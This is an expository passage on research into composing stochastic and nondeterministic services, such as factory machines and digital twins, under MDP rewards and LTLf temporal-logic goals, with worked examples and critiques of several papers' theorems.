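From 2021 De Giacomo's group applied the method to factories. In *Digital Twins Composition via Markov Decision Processes*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2021) treat each machine or worker as an available behaviour, described by its digital twin, an up-to-date digital record of a physical object and its condition. They again allowed behaviours to have random outcomes, as Yadav and Sardina had in 2011, whereas the 2017 model had left these out for simplicity. They also introduced separate rewards for each behaviour, which can be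 negative to represent the cost of using it.

The MDP needs only two changes. The probability of each next state is now the probability of the next request times the probability of the behaviour's reaction, and the reward is the target's reward plus the behaviour's.

The example is a ceramics factory with eight steps, from provisioning and moulding to a second baking and shipping. Machines usually do a step more cheaply than people, but they can break and then need repair. Suppose a machine costs 1 per job, breaks 30% of the time and costs 10 to repair. Without discounting, its expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so a worker who costs 3 is the better choice.

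These numbers change as machines wear out. In the journal version, *Digital twin composition in smart manufacturing via Markov decision processes* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2023), the controller therefore reads each twin's current costs and probability of breaking whenever production of a new product or batch starts, and computes a new policy. The new policy may assign a worker a step that a machine did in the previous batch.

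Adding the two kinds of reward can make it optimal for the controller to serve fewer requests. The 2021 paper states that an optimal controller still realizes the target if the target is realizable, every history has positive value, and the target's rewards always exceed the behaviours' rewards. In the MDP, these conditions don't guarantee that result. For example, with the earlier target, where clients request b 90% of the time, S2 could be replaced with a machine that can perform a and then either b or c, but incurs a penalty of 0.5 for a. This machine can realize the target alone, for a value of 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. S1 has no penalty and still has a value of 1.81. The optimal policy therefore picks S1 and fails every client who asks for c, even though each target reward is 1 and no behaviour's reward is above 0.

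*Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTLf Task Specifications* (2023) acknowledges that the digital-twin method does not guarantee that the target's rewards take priority. It ranks the chance of completing the task above cost instead of adding the two, so a lower cost can never make up for a lower chance of completion.

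## Temporal-logic goals in place of a target module (2023 to 2026)

In the work described so far, a client chooses the actions and the controller decides only which behaviour performs each one. A factory often has no such client. Someone who orders an electric motor does not mind whether the rotor or the stator is made first, as long as both are ready before assembly. Since 2023, De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo have therefore replaced the target with a goal, a condition on the whole sequence of actions. The controller now chooses the actions as well as the behaviours that perform them.

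This can make an impossible problem easy. In the 2003 example without S3, no controller can serve both b and c after a. If the goal is only "a, then b or c", the controller can meet it by assigning a and then b to S1.

*Composition of Nondeterministic Services for LTL𝑓 Task Specification*, a short workshop paper by De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo (2023), gives the definitions concisely. A controller is a function that takes the sequence of joint states so far and returns a pair (a, i), where a is the next action and i is the behaviour that will perform it. A run succeeds if, at some point, the actions so far satisfy the goal and every behaviour is in a final state. The controller realizes the goal if every run that the behaviours can produce succeeds.

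A formula can also serve as a target in the earlier sense, with a client who may follow any sequence that satisfies it. De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo (2024), in *LTL𝑓 Goal-oriented Service Composition*, point out that the designer can handle this case by converting the formula into a deterministic machine and applying the existing methods from 2013.

### Writing the goal

The goals are formulas of LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi described in 2013. A formula makes a claim about a finite sequence of actions, with exactly one action at each step. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it can use the following:

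- a: the action at this step is a.
- ○φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- ◇φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.

Because the sequence ends, "not next φ" and "next not φ" differ at the last step, where the first is true and the second is false. A weak version of "next", which is automatically true at the last step, handles the cases where this difference matters.

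The running example is the garden from Yadav and Sardina's 2011 paper. The robots must clean at least once, then water and pluck in either order:

clean ∧ ○(clean U ((water ∧ ○pluck) ∨ (pluck ∧ ○water)))

Such formulas are easy to get wrong because maintenance actions also count as steps. *Stochastic service composition for ʟᴛʟf reachability and safety tasks* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Silo, 2026) lists "clean, pluck, empty, water" as a successful run, but this run does not satisfy the paper's formula, which requires watering immediately after plucking. The controller would have to leave the emptying until the end.

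### Computing the winning states

The algorithm treats the behaviours as the controller's opponent in a game:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the actions one by one and accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.
2. Combine the automaton with the behaviours. A product state (q, s₁, …, sₙ) records the automaton's state q and the state of every behaviour. When the controller picks (a, i), the automaton reads a, behaviour i moves to one of its possible next states, and the other behaviours stay where they are.
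3. Let Win₀ be the set of product states in which q is accepting and every behaviour is in a final state.
4. To get Winₖ₊₁, add to Winₖ every product state in which the controller has a choice whose possible outcomes all lie in Winₖ. Repeat until the set stops growing.

Winₖ contains the states from which the controller can force success within k steps. The computation for ND-simulation worked by deletion rather than addition, because there the controller only had to avoid failure.

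In this example, the goal is (a ∧ ○b) ∨ (a ∧ ○c) and there is a single behaviour, M. Action a takes M from m0 to either m1 or m2, unpredictably. M can perform only b in m1 and only c in m2. Both actions lead to m3, M's only final state. A deterministic automaton for the goal starts in q0, moves to q1 on a, and then moves to the accepting state q2 on b or c. The computation below leaves out product states that cannot arise.

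| Set | States added |
|---|---|
| Win₀ | (q2, m3) |
| Win₁ | (q1, m1), by choosing b; (q1, m2), by choosing c |
| Win₂ | (q0, m0), by choosing a |

The initial state is in Win₂, so a controller exists. It performs action a, observes M, and then performs whichever action M is ready for.

### An automaton that commits too early

A deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while a nondeterministic one is at most singly exponential. A nondeterministic automaton may have several moves for the same action, and it accepts if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. To avoid the larger automaton, *Composition of Nondeterministic and Stochastic Services for LTLf Task Specifications* uses a nondeterministic one and lets the controller choose the automaton's moves. In each round, the controller picks an action, a behaviour and the automaton's next state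 before seeing how the behaviour reacts.

The preprint has a theorem that this game finds a controller whenever one exists. M is a counterexample, though De Giacomo and colleagues do not discuss such a case. The standard translation of (a ∧ ○b) ∨ (a ∧ ○c) gives an automaton with two moves on a, one to a state qb that requires b next and one to a state qc that requires c next. Win₁ then contains (qb, m1) and (qc, m2), but (qb, m2) and (qc, m1) are never added. When the controller performs a, M may go to m2 if the controller moves to qb, or to m1 if it moves to qc, so the initial state is never added either. The method therefore reports that no controller exists.

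One inference in the completeness proof is invalid. The proof constructs a run in which the automaton never accepts and concludes that the actions do not satisfy the formula. This does not follow for a nondeterministic automaton, because other moves on the same actions might have led to acceptance.

Any controller the method finds will work, but the method can miss one that exists, depending on how the designer writes the goal. The formula a ∧ ○(b ∨ c) means the same as the first formula, but its translation has a single state after a that allows either action, so the method finds a controller. The preprint's probabilistic version has the same defect. If M goes to m1 or m2 with equal probability, the method gives ½ as the best chance of success for the first formula, when the true answer is 1.

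In their 2024 workshop paper, De Giacomo and colleagues kept the nondeterministic automaton. They argued that its choices do not directly interfere with those of the behaviours, because the controller chooses every action that the goal mentions. M is an example where they can interfere, because the controller chooses the next action after action a, but M has left it only one that works.

The same paper translates the game into a planning problem, so that existing planners can build the automaton piece by piece as they search. In this translation the planner updates the automaton after the behaviour has reacted, which is late enough to solve the example with M but too early if the unpredictable step comes later. For example, if the goal is (a ∧ ○(d ∧ ○b)) ∨ (a ∧ ○(d ∧ ○c)) and the behaviour becomes ready for b or c only after d, the planner has to commit to one half of the formula after a,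 before the behaviour's reaction to d determines which half is needed.

De Giacomo and colleagues conjectured in 2023 and 2024 that the problem requires exactly single-exponential time in the size of the formula, but this now looks doubtful. A behaviour like M in effect lets an opponent dictate some of the actions, and they note in the 2024 paper that planning for LTLf goals is complete for double-exponential time when the goal mentions things the controller cannot control. Composition with such behaviours can encode problems of that kind, so it should be just as hard.

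The 2026 paper defines only deterministic automata, which handle M correctly, and gives the complexity as at most double-exponential in the formula, exponential in the number of behaviours and polynomial in their sizes. A sentence before the theorem on safety tasks still describes the product as single-exponential, apparently a leftover. De Giacomo and colleagues do not comment on the change, but they call the new bound analogous to the one for nondeterministic behaviours in their 2025 journal article, *Service composition for LTLf task specifications*.

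### Probability first, then cost

The 2026 paper extends a conference paper, *Composition of stochastic services for LTLf goal specifications* (2024). In both, behaviours have random outcomes and costs, as in the digital-twin method, but the controller now has two objectives in strict order:

1. Make the probability of success as high as possible.
2. Among the controllers that achieve this, minimize the expected cost of the successful runs.

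This is a lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. It replaces the digital-twin method's single sum of rewards and costs.

In the 2026 version of the garden, for example, two robots can pluck, B2 and B3. B3 costs less, but plucking has a 10% chance of putting it in a state from which it can never reach a final state. The controller therefore uses B2, and would do so however much B2 cost.

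The product of automaton and behaviours is now a Markov decision process, which the controller solves in two stages. The first computes the highest achievable probability of success from each state and keeps only the choices that attain it. Some of these choices may postpone success forever, because waiting does not reduce the probability of success if the controller can still succeed later. The second stage discards the states from which success is impossible and finds the lowest-cost way to finish using the remaining choices. Every action has a positive cost, so waiting forever would have infinite cost, and the optimal controller avoids it. Damien Busatto-Gaston and colleagues devised this procedure in 2023 to minimize the number of steps, and De Giacomo and colleagues replaced steps with costs. Both stages take time polynomial in the size of the product.

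### Probability 1 is not a guarantee

Both the 2023 preprint and the 2026 paper state that a controller realizes a goal exactly when its probability of success is 1, where "realizes" means, as before, that every run must succeed. A controller that always succeeds does so with probability 1, but the converse fails when a behaviour can keep retrying, a case neither paper considers.

Suppose the goal is ◇a and two machines can perform a. Both start in a final state.

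- G always finishes the job and costs 3.
- F costs 1 per attempt and finishes half the time. After a failed attempt it is in a non-final state, where all it can do is try again.

F needs two attempts on average, so its expected cost is 2. The chance that it fails n times in a row is 0.5ⁿ, which tends to zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. The two machines are equal on the first objective and F is better on the second, so the optimal controller uses F. But the behaviour's transitions allow an endless run in which F fails every time. Even though that run has probability 0, it means that the optimal controller does not realize the goal, while a controller that uses G does.

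This also refutes the next theorem in both papers, which states that if some controller realizes the goal, every optimal controller does. The proofs infer that all runs are successful from the fact that the successful runs have total probability 1, but an unsuccessful run can be possible and still have probability 0.

Based on the theorems, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest testing whether a goal is achievable when the probabilities are unknown by assigning any probabilities to the possible outcomes and checking whether the best chance of success is 1. With F alone, it is 1, although no controller can guarantee the goal. The check establishes only whether the controller can always keep success within reach, so that it succeeds unless the outcomes are unfavourable for ever. Planning researchers call this strong cyclic planning. It may be enough for a machine whose attempts are independent,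 but not if "unpredictable" covers a worn tool that will fail every time.

### Goals that must never fail

The 2026 paper adds safety tasks. In the tasks described so far, which the paper calls reachability tasks, the formula has to hold once. In a safety task, it has to hold after every step of an endless run, and every behaviour has to be in a final state throughout. The controller first maximizes the probability that this remains true for ever. It then minimizes the average cost per step rather than the total cost, which is infinite for an endless run. The product is the same as before, but the controller has to avoid bad states instead of reaching good ones.

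For safety tasks, success with probability 1 means that no violation is possible. A violation happens after finitely many steps, and any finite run that the behaviours can produce has positive probability. So if a violation were possible, the probability of staying safe would be below 1.

The rule about final states is strict. In the garden example, where the task is □¬pluck, De Giacomo and colleagues had to declare extra states final so that the robots could do anything useful. The machines in their factory example are in a final state only when idle, so under a safety task no controller could start to configure one unless the designer changed which states are final.

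Small recurring risks cause another difficulty, which the paper does not mention. If every action carries at least a 1% risk of violating the task, every controller will eventually violate it with probability 1. The best achievable probability of staying safe is then 0, so a careful controller scores no better than a reckless one. The second objective cannot distinguish them either, because it averages costs over the runs that stay safe, which have total probability 0.

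### Assembling an electric motor

The group's factory example is the assembly of an electric motor. In the simplified version used for experiments in the 2024 workshop paper, the goal requires the stator, the rotor and the inverter before assembly, and at least one of two tests afterwards. Each action has one machine. Some machines never fail, while others may break during their operation and then need repair. Each part of this goal depends only on which actions have already happened, so the automaton's early commitments cause no problems here.

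De Giacomo and colleagues gave the problem to MyND, a planner for actions with uncertain outcomes, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. They increased the number of breakable machines from none to six and compared four versions of their translation. One optimization generally gave the shortest planning times. Another slowed planning, sometimes by a factor of four or five, and many runs timed out when both were used.

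A second scenario, chip production, requires up to twelve operations in a fixed order. With breakable machines, the runs timed out from eight operations onwards. These problems are small. Eight machines with two states each have 2⁸ = 256 joint states, and the automaton only has to track how many of the eight operations are done, which gives roughly 256 × 9 = 2,304 product states. A program that built the product directly and worked backwards should solve this easily, so the timeouts are probably due more to the translation and the planner than to the difficulty of composition.

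The 2026 paper extends the motor process with a mandatory running-in test and optional painting, and permits at most one of the other two tests. Both human workers and machines can perform operations. De Giacomo and colleagues model the case study but do not assign numbers to the probabilities and costs, compute a controller or report running times. They leave an implementation, using the probabilistic model checkers PRISM or Storm, to future work.

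Even without numbers, the model determines some of the controller's choices. A worker who fails enters a state with no way out, which makes the goal unreachable, while a machine that breaks can always be repaired and try again. If both can do the same operation, the strict order of objectives therefore favours the machine, even if it breaks nine times out of ten, repairs are expensive and the worker fails once in a million jobs, whereas the 2021 method could prefer the worker.

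The model also does not represent spoiled parts. The goal refers only to which actions took place, so if a machine breaks while building a stator, the stator counts as built. To make the controller build another, the designer would have to give successful and failed attempts different actions, for instance by adding an inspection step that the machine can perform only after success.
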